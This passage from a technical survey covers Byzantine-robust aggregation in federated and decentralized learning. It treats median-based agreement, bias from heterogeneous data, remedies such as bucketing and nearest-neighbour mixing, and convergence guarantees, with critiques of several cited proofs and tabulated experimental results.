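The five-peer example shows why random deliveries matter. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, each server must use exactly four vectors, including its own. Suppose that each server always receives the Byzantine vector and two of the other three honest vectors, chosen uniformly at random. A server at 0 then has its own 0 and the Byzantine 0. With probability 2/3 it also receives the vector from the other server at 0, and its median stays at 0. With probability 1/3 it receives both vectors from the servers at 1 instead, and its median is 1/2. The servers at 1 behave symmetrically. The gap stays at 1 with probability 64/81, falls to 1/2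 with probability 16/81 and closes with probability 1/81, so on average it shrinks to 8/9.

An attacker who could also delay honest messages could make each server always receive messages from its own side, and the gap would never close. The assumption about deliveries is therefore essential. It is stronger than the usual assumption for asynchronous networks, where the attacker may control the delays.

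Training pulls the servers apart while the medians pull them together. With step size $\eta_t$, the paper's bound is

$$\mathbb E[\Delta_{t+1}]\le(m+A\eta_t)\,\mathbb E[\Delta_t]+B\eta_t ,$$

where $A$ depends on how quickly the gradient changes with the parameters, and $B$ on the noise in the gradients. For a constant small step size, the expected spread settles at or below $B\eta/(1-m-A\eta)$. If the step size tends to zero, so does the spread.

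This result is more secure than the theorem about training that El-Mhamdi and colleagues build on it. They conclude that the gradient of the loss tends to zero at every honest server, but they also assume that the gradient is always longer than a fixed bound. Both can't be true. The argument can at most show that training makes progress while the gradient is longer than the bound. The bound is large because it contains the term $d/\rho$, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With five servers there are 256 delivery patterns, so $\rho$ is at most 1/256, and it falls quickly as the number of servers grows. The proof sketch for the contraction assumes that each server waits for at most half as many vectors as there are honest servers. Together with $q\ge2f+2$ this requires $n\ge5f+4$, so the sketch doesn't cover the smallest systems that the theorem allows.

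In practice, ByzSGD was slower than ordinary training but usable. El-Mhamdi and colleagues report that it converged with about 32% overhead compared with the standard TensorFlow software. Its throughput overhead ranged from 28% to 220% on an asynchronous network, and from 24% to 176% for a version that sends fewer messages but relies on them arriving on time.

### Agreement by taking midpoints

Approximate agreement is also possible without assuming random deliveries. In Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues' *Coordinate-Wise Median in Byzantine Federated Learning*, each peer considers all the medians that could be the honest one and moves to the middle of their range.

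1. Each peer sends its vector to all the others by reliable broadcast. Up to $f$ of the vectors it receives may be Byzantine, and all honest vectors arrive.
2. In each coordinate, the peer finds the range of the medians of all groups of $n-f$ received values. The lowest of these medians comes from dropping the largest values and the highest from dropping the smallest, so the peer needs to compute only two medians per coordinate.
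3. It moves to the midpoint of this range in every coordinate, and the next round begins.

The proof needs $n>3f$ and works one coordinate at a time. Let the honest values lie between 0 and $G$. A group of $n-f$ values has at least $2f+1$ members, so its median has at least $f$ other values on each side and must lie between 0 and $G$. The honest peers' median, $c$, lies in every honest peer's range, since no peer can rule it out. A range that contains $c$ and lies between 0 and $G$ has its midpoint between $c/2$ and $(c+G)/2$. Any two such midpoints are at most $G/2$ apart, so each round at least halves the gap between honest values. Ten rounds reduce it by a factor of about a thousand.

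In the example with eight peers, a peer at 0 holds four 0s and three 1s. Dropping one of the 1s gives the median 0, and dropping one of the 0s gives 1/2, so the peer moves to 1/4. A peer at 1 moves to 3/4, so the gap halves even under the attack that stalled the plain median, which is the worst case that the proof allows.

The 2025 paper by Cambus and colleagues on approximate agreement applies a similar idea to the geometric median. Each peer computes the geometric median of every group of $n-f$ received vectors and finds the smallest box containing these medians. It also drops the $k$ smallest and $k$ largest values in each coordinate, where $k$ is the maximum number of received vectors that can be Byzantine. The ranges of the remaining values form a trusted box. The peer then moves to the midpoint of the intersection of the two boxes.

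They state that the longest edge of the box around the honest vectors halves in each round when $n>3f$. But their proof compares the midpoints of the trusted boxes, while the algorithm uses the midpoints of the intersections, which can be farther apart. One example has four peers, one of them Byzantine, and 17 parameters.

- Honest peers $A$ and $B$ both have 0 in the first coordinate. In each of the other sixteen coordinates, $A$ has −1/2 and $B$ has 1/2.
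- Honest peer $C$ has 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in all others. The honest values in every coordinate therefore span a range of 1.
- Seen from $C$, the other two honest vectors are about 127 degrees apart, so the geometric median of the three is $C$.

If the Byzantine peer sends nothing to $B$, then $B$'s only candidate is $C$, and $B$ moves there. If the Byzantine peer also sends $A$ a copy of $B$'s vector, $A$ holds the values 0, 0, 0 and 1 in the first coordinate. $A$ drops the smallest and the largest, which leaves only zeros, so $A$ stays at 0 while $B$ is now at 1, and the longest edge hasn't shrunk.

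This example shows that the halving claim is false as stated, and the convergence theorem needs another argument. It covers only one round, so it doesn't show that the algorithm can stall forever. Using only the trusted boxes would restore the halving, because they always share an honest value in each coordinate, but the result would then no longer be tied to the geometric median.

Cambus and colleagues also bound the distance between the algorithm's output and the geometric median of the honest vectors. If all candidate medians lie in a ball of radius $r$, the box around them has edges of at most $2r$ and a diagonal of at most $2r\sqrt d$. With a million parameters, the output may be up to $2000\,r$ from the honest median. The minimum-diameter rule always returns one of the candidates in its first round and so stays within $2r$ of the honest median, but it doesn't guarantee agreement because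 peers may choose different candidates. Computing the candidates requires considering at most 45 groups when two of ten peers are Byzantine, but the number of groups becomes unmanageable in large networks, as it does for MinMax-MEB.

### Experiments without a server

In both papers, Cambus and colleagues tested their algorithms on ten simulated peers that learned to recognise handwritten digits. The peers exchanged gradients instead of parameters, several times per training step. One or two peers attacked by reversing the sign of their gradients. The table gives the accuracy when the peers' data differed slightly, with a few peers holding somewhat more or fewer examples of a digit than the rest.

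| Rule | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum diameter, geometric median | 77.8% | 65%, unstable |
| Hyperbox, geometric median | 78.8% | 62% |
| Minimum diameter, coordinate-wise median | 74% | not tested |
| Hyperbox, coordinate-wise median | unstable | not tested |
| Either method with means | failed | failed |

Median-based rules clearly did better than mean-based ones in these tests, but working without a server reduced accuracy. With a central server and one attacker, the methods based on geometric medians reached over 91% accuracy on similar data. Every rule failed without a server when each peer had examples of at most two digits.

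With coordinate-wise medians, the minimum-diameter rule worked in the experiments even though it can stall before reaching agreement, and the hyperbox rule was unstable despite a sound proof that it converges. The experiments can't establish both papers' conclusion that convergence of the agreement step doesn't determine whether the model learns, because the attack wasn't designed to prevent agreement. When a Byzantine peer sends the same reversed gradient to everyone, all honest peers have the same ten vectors, so any fixed rule gives them the same result after one exchange. Testing the stalling attack would require Byzantine peers that send their vectors to only some of the others.

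Another weakness of exchanging gradients is that when two peers with different parameters apply the same gradient, the difference between their parameters stays exactly the same. Cambus and colleagues observed that after 100 rounds with mean-based rules, some local models were learning well and others were not. Whatever caused these differences, agreeing on gradients can't repair them, but peers can repair them by taking a median of the parameters themselves, as in ByzSGD.

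### Networks in which peers hear only their neighbours

In the algorithms above, every peer communicates with every other. In larger networks, each peer usually exchanges models with only a few neighbours. Cajaraville-Aboy, Fernández-Vilas and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Aggregation for Securing Decentralized Federated Learning*, study such a network, in which peers train locally, send their whole models to their neighbours and combine what they receive. They compare rules designed for a central server, including the coordinate-wise median, with their own rule, WFAgg. WFAgg passes the received models through several filters, some of which also track how a neighbour's models change over time. In their image-classification experiments, where all peers had similar data, WFAgg was more accurate than the rules designed for a server.

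As they point out, the share of hostile peers differs from one neighbourhood to another, the same problem that arises with groups in a tree. Suppose that each peer has four neighbours and takes the median of their models and its own. Three hostile neighbours can then control the result, even in a network of thousands. If 20% of peers are hostile and their positions are random, a given honest peer has a 2.7% chance of having at least three hostile neighbours. In a network of a hundred peers, that is about two of the eighty honest ones. These two then pass the attacker's model on to their own neighbours, so from the second round on, more peers send out the attacker's model than the attacker controls.

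## When honest models differ from one another

A median limits the influence of every minority, including an honest one. Hospitals treat different patients and phone owners photograph different things, so honest participants send systematically different models. A median can therefore leave out honest participants with unusual data, just as it leaves out attackers.

### Missing the honest mean without an attacker

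Suppose three honest participants fit a single number $x$, and participant $i$ has the loss $\tfrac12(x-a_i)^2$, which is lowest at $a_i$. If these optima are 0, 0 and 3, the average loss is lowest at their mean, 1, but their median is 0. Moving from 1 to 0 raises the third participant's loss from 2 to 4.5 and lowers the loss of each of the other two from 0.5 to 0. With more participants, if 60% submit 0, the median is 0 whatever the other 40% submit. The same holds for geometric medians of vectors.

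Further training doesn't close the gap. Suppose three participants have optima 0, 1 and 5, whose mean is 2. Their gradients at any $x$ are $x$, $x-1$ and $x-5$, so the median gradient is always $x-1$. Descent using the median stops at 1, where the average gradient is still −1. The result is the same if participants send models instead of gradients. If each moves a fraction $c$ of the way from $x$ to its own optimum, the median of the local models is $x+c(1-x)$, and training again settles at 1.

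The gap does have an upper limit. Let $\mu$ be the mean of $n$ honest models and $m$ their geometric median. Since $m$ minimises the average distance,

$$\lVert\mu-m\rVert\le\frac1n\sum_i\lVert w_i-m\rVert\le\frac1n\sum_i\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert\le\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\lVert w_i-\mu\rVert^2}.$$

The distance between the median and the mean is therefore at most the root-mean-square distance of the participants' models from the mean. It nearly reaches this limit when participants split almost evenly between two values.

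In high dimension, random noise makes the geometric median favour the larger group of models less. Suppose 60% of the models scatter around one centre and 40% around another, a distance $\Delta$ away, and that independent noise puts each model about $\sigma$ from its centre. The mean lies 40% of the way from the larger group's centre to the smaller one's. The geometric median lies where the pulls of the two groups balance, which is 38% of the way if $\sigma=\Delta$, 26% if $\sigma=\Delta/3$ and only 9% if $\sigma=\Delta/10$. The minority therefore has less influence when participants compute their models more precisely. Computing gradients on larger batches of examples reduces $\sigma$ but leaves $\Delta$ unchanged, so it can increase the bias toward the larger group.

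Participants could add noise on purpose. If three participants submitting 0, 0 and 3 each add normal noise with standard deviation 3, the expected median rises from 0 to about 0.92. But the median from a single round then has a standard deviation of about 2, and the wider spread of submissions lets attackers shift the median further.

The bias is large in practice. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 20 honest participants and no attackers. Some digits were much rarer than others. When every participant had a random sample of the data, the geometric median reached 98.6% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median 97.7%. When participants held different digits, their accuracies fell to 82.6% and 80.4%, while the plain mean stayed at 98.8%. According to the paper, accuracies this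 low correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits.

### Copying an honest participant

Attackers can increase the bias by making one honest participant count several times. In the mimic attack, introduced by Karimireddy and colleagues, all hostile participants copy the vector of one honest participant. A filter that judges vectors by their content can't reject the copies without also rejecting the original. If the honest vectors form two groups of similar size, a few copies are enough to determine which group the median is close to.

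The mean moves much less. Five copies among 25 submissions move it one fifth of the way from the honest mean towards the copied vector. In an experiment with these numbers, where each honest participant had data for only a few digits, the mean reached 92.7% accuracy, the geometric median 78.9% and the coordinate-wise median 64.3%. The mean did best here only because these attackers sent nothing extreme. With evenly mixed data, both medians stayed above 90%.

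No aggregation rule can fully eliminate the problem, because the server can't tell an honest participant with unusual data from a hostile one. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, the squared gradient at the end of training can be as large as a constant times $\delta\zeta^2$, where $\delta$ is the hostile share and $\zeta^2$ bounds the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean. This lower bound on the error disappears if the model can fit every honest participant's data at once, because all honest gradients are then zero at the same point. Otherwise, a remedy can at best make the error shrink in proportion to $\delta$, which a plain median doesn't do.

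### Averaging before taking the median

Three remedies average some of the vectors before applying a median, so that the median's inputs differ less from one another. The oldest, by Chen and colleagues, takes the geometric median of group averages. The server divides the participants into $k$ groups of equal size before training and keeps the same groups in every round.

With $k=1$ this is the plain mean, and with one participant per group it is the geometric median. Each hostile participant can spoil one group, so $k$ must exceed $2f$. For example, 100 participants, five of them hostile, could form 20 groups of five, of which at most a quarter are bad. More groups tolerate more attackers, but the error bound grows with $\sqrt k$. With $k$ slightly above $2f$, the bound is of order $\sqrt{df/N}$ for $d$ parameters and $N$ training examples, which is $\sqrt f$ times the best possible error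 without attackers. Chen and colleagues suspect this trade-off may come from their proof rather than from the problem.

The paper's theory assumes that all examples come from the same distribution, so averaging gradients within groups reduces sampling noise. Because the groups are fixed, averaging may not reduce the differences caused by heterogeneous data. If each group contains participants with similar data, such as hospitals from one region, the group averages differ as much as the individual gradients did. The paper's case for the method is mathematical, with linear regression as the worked example.

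Bucketing draws new groups at random in every round.

1. The server shuffles the $n$ submitted vectors.
2. It cuts the shuffled list into buckets of $s$ vectors and averages each bucket.
3. It applies a median or another robust rule to the averages.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this divides the expected squared difference between clean inputs by $s$ but can multiply the hostile share by up to $s$. With 20 senders, two of them hostile, and buckets of two, the expected squared difference halves and the hostile share usually rises from 10% to 20%. The share stays at 10% if both hostile vectors land in the same bucket, which happens once in 19 rounds on average.

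Whether this exchange is worthwhile depends on the hostile share $a$. By the angle argument, the geometric median's squared error is at most $2(1-a)/(1-2a)$ times the honest variance $V$. In the example, bucketing lowers this limit from $2.25V$ to about $1.33V$, measured from the mean of the clean buckets. With four hostile senders instead of two, bucketing raises the limit from $2.67V$ to $3V$. The limits with and without bucketing are equal when about 19% of the senders are hostile, and at 25% buckets of two can fail completely.

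Small buckets also can't ensure that every minority affects the median. If 60% of many participants submit 0 and 40% submit 1, the averages of random pairs are 0, 0.5 and 1 in the proportions 36%, 48% and 16%. Their median is 0.5, which is much closer to the mean of 0.4 than the plain median of 0 is. But if only 20% submit 1, then 64% of the pairs contain none of them, and the median is still 0. Buckets of four would give a median of 0.25, but attackers making up one eighth of the participants could then corrupt half the buckets.

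Nearest-neighbour mixing, from Allouah and colleagues, avoids random groups.

1. For each submitted vector, the server finds the $n-f$ vectors closest to it, including the vector itself.
2. It replaces the submitted vector with the average of these.
3. It applies a robust rule to the $n$ averages.

A hostile vector can enter an honest participant's average only by displacing an honest vector that is at least as far away, which limits the damage it can do. If $f=0$, every vector becomes the overall mean, so the heterogeneity bias disappears. Suppose the server allows for one attacker among ten participants, but all ten are honest and submit six 0s and four 1s. Each 0 becomes 1/3, because its nine nearest vectors include three of the 1s, and each 1 becomes 4/9. The median of these averages is 1/3, while the mean of the submitted values is 0.4.

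If a rule is $(f,\kappa)$-robust, Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing first lowers its constant to at most

$$\kappa'=\frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa+1).$$

For the geometric median with one hostile participant among 1,000, mixing lowers the constant from about 2 to 0.024. With two among 20, the formula gives 2.9, which is worse than the 2.25 without mixing, so the theorem helps only when attackers are rare. The server must also compare all pairs of vectors, which takes time proportional to $n^2d$.

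### What the remedies gained in experiments

In experiments by Karimireddy and colleagues, buckets of two recovered most of the lost accuracy. Without attackers, they raised the geometric median's accuracy from 82.6% to 97.3% and the coordinate-wise median's from 80.4% to 95.6%. Under the mimic attack, the geometric median rose from 78.9% to 91.2% and the coordinate-wise median from 64.3% to 78.6%. However, the researchers mainly recommend centred clipping, which shortens each vector's difference from a starting guess to a fixed length before averaging. Even without buckets, it reached 98.8% when there were no attackers and 91.5% under the mimic attack, but the server has to choose a suitable length. Where that is difficult, the researchers suggest the geometric median with bucketing.

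Bucketing did much worse in the tests of Allouah and colleagues, who also trained on handwritten digits. Four of the 17 participants were hostile, and the honest ones had extremely different data. The table gives each method's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Without attackers, ordinary training reached 98.0%.

| Rule | On its own | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
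| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Allouah and colleagues blame the randomness of bucketing, since an unlucky shuffle may leave the averages as different as before. Another likely reason is that bucketing can raise the hostile share. Buckets of two would turn 17 vectors into nine averages, four of which could be bad. Trimming four values from each end would then leave only the median, which would explain why the two coordinate-wise rules give identical results with bucketing.

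Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case result, but it wasn't best against every attack. Against an attack that hides small shifts within the spread of the honest vectors, the geometric median reached 92.0% on its own and 81.3% with mixing. The geometric median alone might be a better choice if this attack is expected.

Another approach makes the honest vectors more alike before participants send them. In *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025) consider participants that have different proportions of each class but similar examples within a class. The participants agree on target proportions $q^c$. Participant $i$, whose data contain class $c$ in proportion $p_i^c$, multiplies the loss on each example of that class by $q^c/p_i^c$. If its data are one half dogs, one third flowers and one sixth frogs, and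 the target is equal proportions, the weights are 2/3, 1 and 2. With enough data, its gradient is close to that of a participant with balanced data.

They compared this reweighting with the other remedies under the same five types of attack. The next table shows the digit-recognition results for their most heterogeneous setting, averaged over four aggregation rules, all attacks and the whole of training.

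| Hostile participants | No remedy | Bucketing | Nearest-neighbour mixing | Reweighting | Reweighting and mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.9% | 93.3% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 | 84.6% | 89.6% | 91.5% | 93.0% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 58.8% | 58.8% | 67.5% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| 8 | 17.3% | 17.3% | 35.2% | 54.5% | 64.6% |

With six or more attackers, bucketing gives the same results as no remedy, presumably because safe buckets could hold only one vector. Reweighting helps most when there are many attackers, but it can't supply examples of a class that a participant lacks. On Purchase100, which has 100 classes, it reached 63.2% with two attackers in the most heterogeneous setting, while mixing reached 69.6%. The target proportions don't have to match the real ones. If the server calculates them from what participants report, hostile participants can lie about their data, but Erbani and colleagues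 found that such lies had limited influence and that reweighting still clearly improved results overall.

### When a plain weighted mean does better

The mean fails against participants that can send anything, but some attackers can only corrupt their training labels. For example, users of a social network might mark harmful posts as safe while their devices run the training software correctly. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies peers that train locally and exchange models with their neighbours, and shows that the weighted mean can beat robust rules against such attackers.

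False labels cause limited damage because they change gradients by a limited amount. In softmax regression, a linear classifier, the gradient on one example is the product of its features and the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. Changing the label therefore changes the gradient by at most $\sqrt2$ times the length of the feature vector. If every poisoned gradient lies within $A$ of the honest mean and a share $\delta$ of the participants is poisoned, the overall mean is at most $\delta A$ from the honest mean. A median may be off by much more. If nine honest participants submit six 0s and three 3s, their mean is 1. A poisoned participant that submits −3 moves the mean to 0.6, but the median is 0.

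Let $\xi$ be the largest distance of an honest gradient from the honest mean. If the data differ so much that $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, Peng and colleagues find that the squared gradient after long training is of order $\delta^2\xi^2$ for the weighted mean and $\delta_{\max}^2\xi^2$ for the best robust rules in the class they analyse, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest poisoned share in any honest participant's neighbourhood. The mean therefore has the advantage if $\delta$, the poisoned share in the whole network, is lower than $\delta_{\max}$. Two other conditions can favour it.

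- The honest participants are connected only through poisoned ones. A rule that ignores a poisoned participant then also cuts the link between the honest groups, whereas the mean still passes their information on.
- The connections among honest participants are sparse and some neighbourhoods have a high poisoned share.

In the experiments, one of ten participants reversed its labels, turning each digit $b$ into $9-b$. When each participant had examples of only one digit, the weighted mean was among the best rules in a well-connected network and the best in two sparse ones. In a network where the participants formed a line, the accuracy of several robust rules, including the geometric median, dropped severely. When all participants had similar data, every rule did well, and some robust rules did better than the mean in one of the sparse networks.

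With a central server, every honest participant effectively has the same neighbourhood, so $\delta_{\max}=\delta$ and the network gives the mean no advantage. The mean may still beat a median, whose bias doesn't disappear as $\delta$ shrinks. But the result assumes that attackers can change only labels. One participant that sends an arbitrary model can still control the mean, and in Hoang's regression attack, choosing the features and label of a single example is enough.

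### When parameters are comparable

Two neural networks can have very different parameters and compute the same function. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

$$v_1\max(0,u_1x)+v_2\max(0,u_2x).$$

With $u=(1,-1)$ and $v=(1,1)$, the output is $|x|$. Swapping the two units gives $u=(-1,1)$ and the same output. The average of these two networks has $u=(0,0)$, so its output is always 0.

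Medians have the same problem. If two participants use one order and two use the other, the coordinate-wise median is the network that always outputs 0, which is also one of many geometric medians. If the split is three to two, both medians return the majority's network, which is a perfect result. But they treat the other two participants as outliers, although their networks are just as good, so the medians can't tolerate an attacker as well.

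The units in a 100-unit hidden layer can appear in about $9\times10^{157}$ orders, so participants that start from independent random parameters will practically never end up with the same one. Their models are also nearly equidistant from one another, which puts the geometric median close to the mean, and McMahan and colleagues found that averaging such networks gives a bad model. If participants start from the same parameters, each hidden unit has the same initial role in every model. Short local training tends to preserve that role, but long training on very different data may not.

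The bounds on hostile influence hold whether or not the honest models order their hidden units the same way, but they limit only a distance between parameters. That distance is informative about the combined model's quality only if networks with parameters close to the honest ones also work well. Gradients don't have the ordering problem because everybody computes them at the same $w_t$. Linear regression has no hidden units to reorder, so a median of separately trained linear models is meaningful without a shared start.

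### Combining predictions instead

Participants that can't share a starting point, or don't want to reveal their models, can combine their predictions instead. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) describes federated inference, in which each participant keeps its own model. The server sends an input to all participants, and each returns a probability for every class. The server then combines these probabilities to pick a class. The order of hidden units doesn't matter, and the models may even have different architectures.

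The influence of hostile participants is also easier to limit, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If $f$ of $n$ participants lie, the average probability of any class changes by at most $f/n$. The plain average still picks the right class if the honest average puts that class ahead of the runner-up by more than $2f/n$. With four hostile participants out of 17, this threshold is about 0.47.

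A robust rule can do better when the honest predictions agree closely. Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean picks the same class as the honest average if the margin is at least

$$\frac{2\sigma_x\,(\sqrt{\kappa n}+\sqrt f)}{\sqrt{n-f}} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the trimmed mean's robustness constant and $\sigma_x$ is the largest standard deviation of the participants' honest probabilities for any class. For four hostile participants out of 17, this is about $5.6\,\sigma_x$, which is a better guarantee than 0.47 only if $\sigma_x$ is below 0.084. Being close to the honest average isn't enough without such a margin. If the average gives two classes 50% and 49.9%, a tiny error can reverse their order.

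Heterogeneity remains a problem because a median of predictions can ignore the few participants that have seen a rare class. Dhasade and colleagues therefore train a neural network to combine the lists. Its output doesn't depend on the order of the participants, which reduces the number of ways to choose four attackers among 17 from 57,120 to 2,380. Training uses a sample of these choices with corrupted predictions, and the method adds a robust averaging step when the system is in use.

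They measured accuracy with four hostile participants out of 17, under the most harmful of five attacks. Adding the full set of protections to the same kind of network raised accuracy from 46.0% to 51.4% on CIFAR-10, from 47.4% to 68.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 76.4% to 77.5% on a set of news articles. They report gains of 4.7 to 22.2 percentage points over existing robust rules. The drawback is that federated inference never produces a single shared model, so every prediction requires answers from many participants.

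## Training with median aggregation: guarantees and measured results

Training combines vectors hundreds or thousands of times, and attackers can interfere each time. For well-behaved losses, the errors they cause stay bounded. The model approaches the best one until it reaches an error floor, a remaining distance that further rounds can't reduce. The floor depends on how accurate each aggregation is, and therefore on how much the honest participants disagree.

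### From one aggregation to a whole training run

Let $F$ be the average loss of the honest participants and $w^*$ the model that minimises it. In each round the server takes the step $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta g_t$, where the aggregated gradient $g_t$ lies within $\alpha$ of the true gradient $\nabla F(w_t)$. Suppose that the curvature of $F$ lies between $\mu>0$ and $L$ in every direction, so $F$ is strongly convex and smooth, and that $\eta\le1/L$. Let $D_t=\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert$ be the distance from the current model to the minimiser.

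1. The true gradient at $w_t$ equals $H(w_t-w^*)$, where $H$ is the average matrix of second derivatives on the segment from $w^*$ to $w_t$. Its eigenvalues lie between $\mu$ and $L$.
2. A step with the true gradient therefore multiplies the displacement $w_t-w^*$ by $I-\eta H$, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and $1-\eta\mu$. The distance shrinks to at most $(1-\eta\mu)D_t$.
3. The aggregation error moves the result by at most $\eta\alpha$, so $D_{t+1}\le(1-\eta\mu)D_t+\eta\alpha$.
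4. Over many rounds, each old error shrinks along with the distance. The errors add up to at most $\eta\alpha\,(1+(1-\eta\mu)+(1-\eta\mu)^2+\dots)=\alpha/\mu$.

After $T$ rounds,

$$D_T\;\le\;(1-\eta\mu)^T D_0+\frac{\alpha}{\mu}.$$

With $\mu=1$, $L=10$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a model that starts at distance 100 from the optimum is within 1.02 of it after 50 rounds and within 0.51 after 100. It may never get closer than 0.5.

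A smaller step size slows training but leaves the error floor at $\alpha/\mu$. Smaller steps do reduce the error from random noise, because they average over more rounds and the noise in different rounds partly cancels. Attackers can push in the same direction every round, so their errors need not cancel. If $F(w)=\mu w^2/2$ and they always shift the gradient by $-\alpha$, training converges to exactly $w=\alpha/\mu$.

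The University of Washington's *Lecture 17* (2025) uses this kind of argument to turn any robust estimate of a mean into a robust training method. Its inequality has $\alha$ where $\eta\alpha$ belongs, which overstates the error per step when $\eta$ is below 1. For the geometric median with robustness constant $\kappa$, $\alpha\le\sqrt\kappa\,\zeta$ if the honest gradients have a root-mean-square distance of at most $\zeta$ from their mean at every model. With two hostile participants out of ten, the angle argument gives $\kappa=2.67$ and a floor of $1.63\,\zeta/\mu$. With four, the floor rises to $2.45\,\zeta/\mu$.

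The lecture also describes a method that trains first and looks for outliers afterwards. The server minimises the average loss over all the data, corrupt examples included, so the average gradient at the resulting model is zero. It then runs an outlier filter on the individual gradients. If the filter certifies that their average is within $\alpha$ of the honest average, then the honest average has length at most $\alpha$, and training is finished. Otherwise the filter removes more bad examples than good ones, and the server trains again. In theory the number of repetitions may be proportional to the number of parameters, but the lecture reports that a few seem to be enough in practice.

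### What remains true for neural networks

The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so descent may approach a stationary point that isn't the global minimum. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$ and $\eta\le1/L$, one step with an error of at most $\alpha$ gives

$$F(w_{t+1})\;\le\;F(w_t)-\frac\eta2\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert^2+\frac\eta2\alpha^2 .$$

The loss is therefore certain to fall as long as the true gradient is longer than $\alpha$. Summing over $T$ rounds shows that the average squared length of the gradient is at most

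$$\frac{2\,(F(w_0)-F_{\min})}{\eta T}+\alpha^2 ,$$

where $F_{\min}$ is the lowest possible loss. The floor now limits the length of the gradient. A model with a short gradient may still be poor, for example on a plateau.

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition excludes such plateaus by requiring $\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2\ge2\mu\,(F(w)-F_{\min})$ for every model $w$. Under this condition, the loss itself approaches a level at most $\alpha^2/(2\mu)$ above its minimum, even if $F$ isn't convex.

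### Combining once or after every round

Feng, Xu and Mannor's method takes the geometric median only once, after local training. Attackers get only one chance to interfere, but the server can't correct the result later, and each participant needs enough data to train a good model alone.

RFA, Pillutla and colleagues' method, instead combines models after every round of local training. In each round the server picks $m$ devices at random, and each runs a few steps of stochastic gradient descent from the shared model. The sample must be large enough to keep corrupt devices in the minority. If 30% of all devices are corrupt, a sample of ten contains at least five corrupt ones 15% of the time. A sample of a hundred contains at least fifty only about twice in 100,000 draws.

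Pillutla and colleagues first bound the loss after a single exact aggregation. If corrupt devices hold a share $a$ of the weight and every honest model is within $R$ of $w^*$, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most $4LR^2/(1-2a)^2$. The bound doesn't require convexity. For $a=0.3$ it is $25\,LR^2$, but using the Euclidean deviation constant lowers it to $0.61\,LR^2$.

Their theorem on a whole training run applies under much narrower assumptions. All devices draw data from the same distribution, and the model is a least-squares fit on fixed features of bounded size. The loss is strongly convex and smooth, and the features can represent the true relationship up to noise. Each device averages the second half of its local iterates, and the server computes the exact median. Under these assumptions, training converges with high probability for any corrupt share below one half if $m$ is large enough.

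Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity*, object that RFA's theory requires a minimum number of local steps. A simple proof shows how such a requirement can arise. Suppose that local training brings an honest model from distance $D_t$ to within $qD_t+s$ of $w^*$, where $q<1$ and $s$ covers noise and differences in data. The deviation bound with $w^*$ as its centre gives

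$$D_{t+1}\le C\,(qD_t+s),$$

which guarantees progress only if $Cq<1$. Suppose that 30% of participants are hostile and that each local step shrinks the distance by 1%. The triangle bound, $C=3.5$, then requires 125 local steps per round, whereas the Euclidean bound, $C=1.107$, requires only 11.

The requirement disappears if the proof uses the honest mean as the centre instead, because the deviation constant $C$ then multiplies only the disagreement between honest models, not their common distance from the optimum. If the honest models lie within $r$ of their mean, then $D_{t+1}\le qD_t+s+Cr$. For any $q<1$, this bound shrinks to a floor as long as $r$ stays bounded.

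Zuo and colleagues propose the Robust Average Gradient Algorithm (RAGA), which allows any number of local steps and takes the geometric median of the gradients that participants collect during these steps. If all participants use the same constant step size and send the sum of their local gradients, this is the same as taking the geometric median of the local models, because each sum is a shifted and rescaled local model. Zuo and colleagues assume that the gradient of the loss changes at a limited rate, that random batches give unbiased gradients with bounded variance, and that the true local gradients have bounded length. Byzantine participants must hold less than half of the data.

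The claimed convergence rate is $1/T^{2/3-\delta}$ for non-convex losses, for any $\delta$ between 0 and 2/3, and exponential for strongly convex ones. In both cases an error remains unless the differences between participants' data vanish. The strongly convex result assumes that gradients have bounded length, but the gradient of a strongly convex loss grows at least in proportion to the distance from the minimum, so this can't be true everywhere. The result can hold only if training stays in a bounded region, which the listed assumptions don't ensure.

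### Momentum and steps of fixed length

In two methods from 2026, participants send their momentum instead of a model or a fresh gradient. Momentum is a running average of past gradients, $v_i\leftarrow(1-\beta)v_i+\beta g_i$, where a smaller $\beta$ gives past gradients more weight. With $\beta=0.1$, random noise eventually shrinks to about 23% of its size in a single gradient. Honest vectors then lie closer together, so attackers can shift the aggregate less. Momentum can't remove differences that come from the data, because those persist from round to round.

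Bolatov and colleagues study losses whose curvature grows with the gradient. Ordinary descent with a fixed step size can diverge on such losses. On $F(w)=w^4$ with step size 0.01, for example, it diverges from any starting point beyond about 7.1. Their server divides the aggregated momentum $v$ by its length, so every step has length $\gamma$ whatever the participants send. One step then satisfies

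$$F(w_{t+1})\le F(w_t)-\gamma\lVert\nabla F(w_t)\rVert+2\gamma\lVert v-\nabla F(w_t)\rVert+\text{terms of order }\gamma^2 .$$

The convergence theorem makes these assumptions:

- The average loss and every honest participant's loss have lower bounds.
- For each honest loss, the gradient changes along a segment at a rate of at most $L_0+L_1G$, where $G$ is the length of the longest gradient on the segment.
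- Random gradients are unbiased and have bounded variance.
- The honest participants' true gradients have a root-mean-square distance of at most $\zeta$ from their mean.
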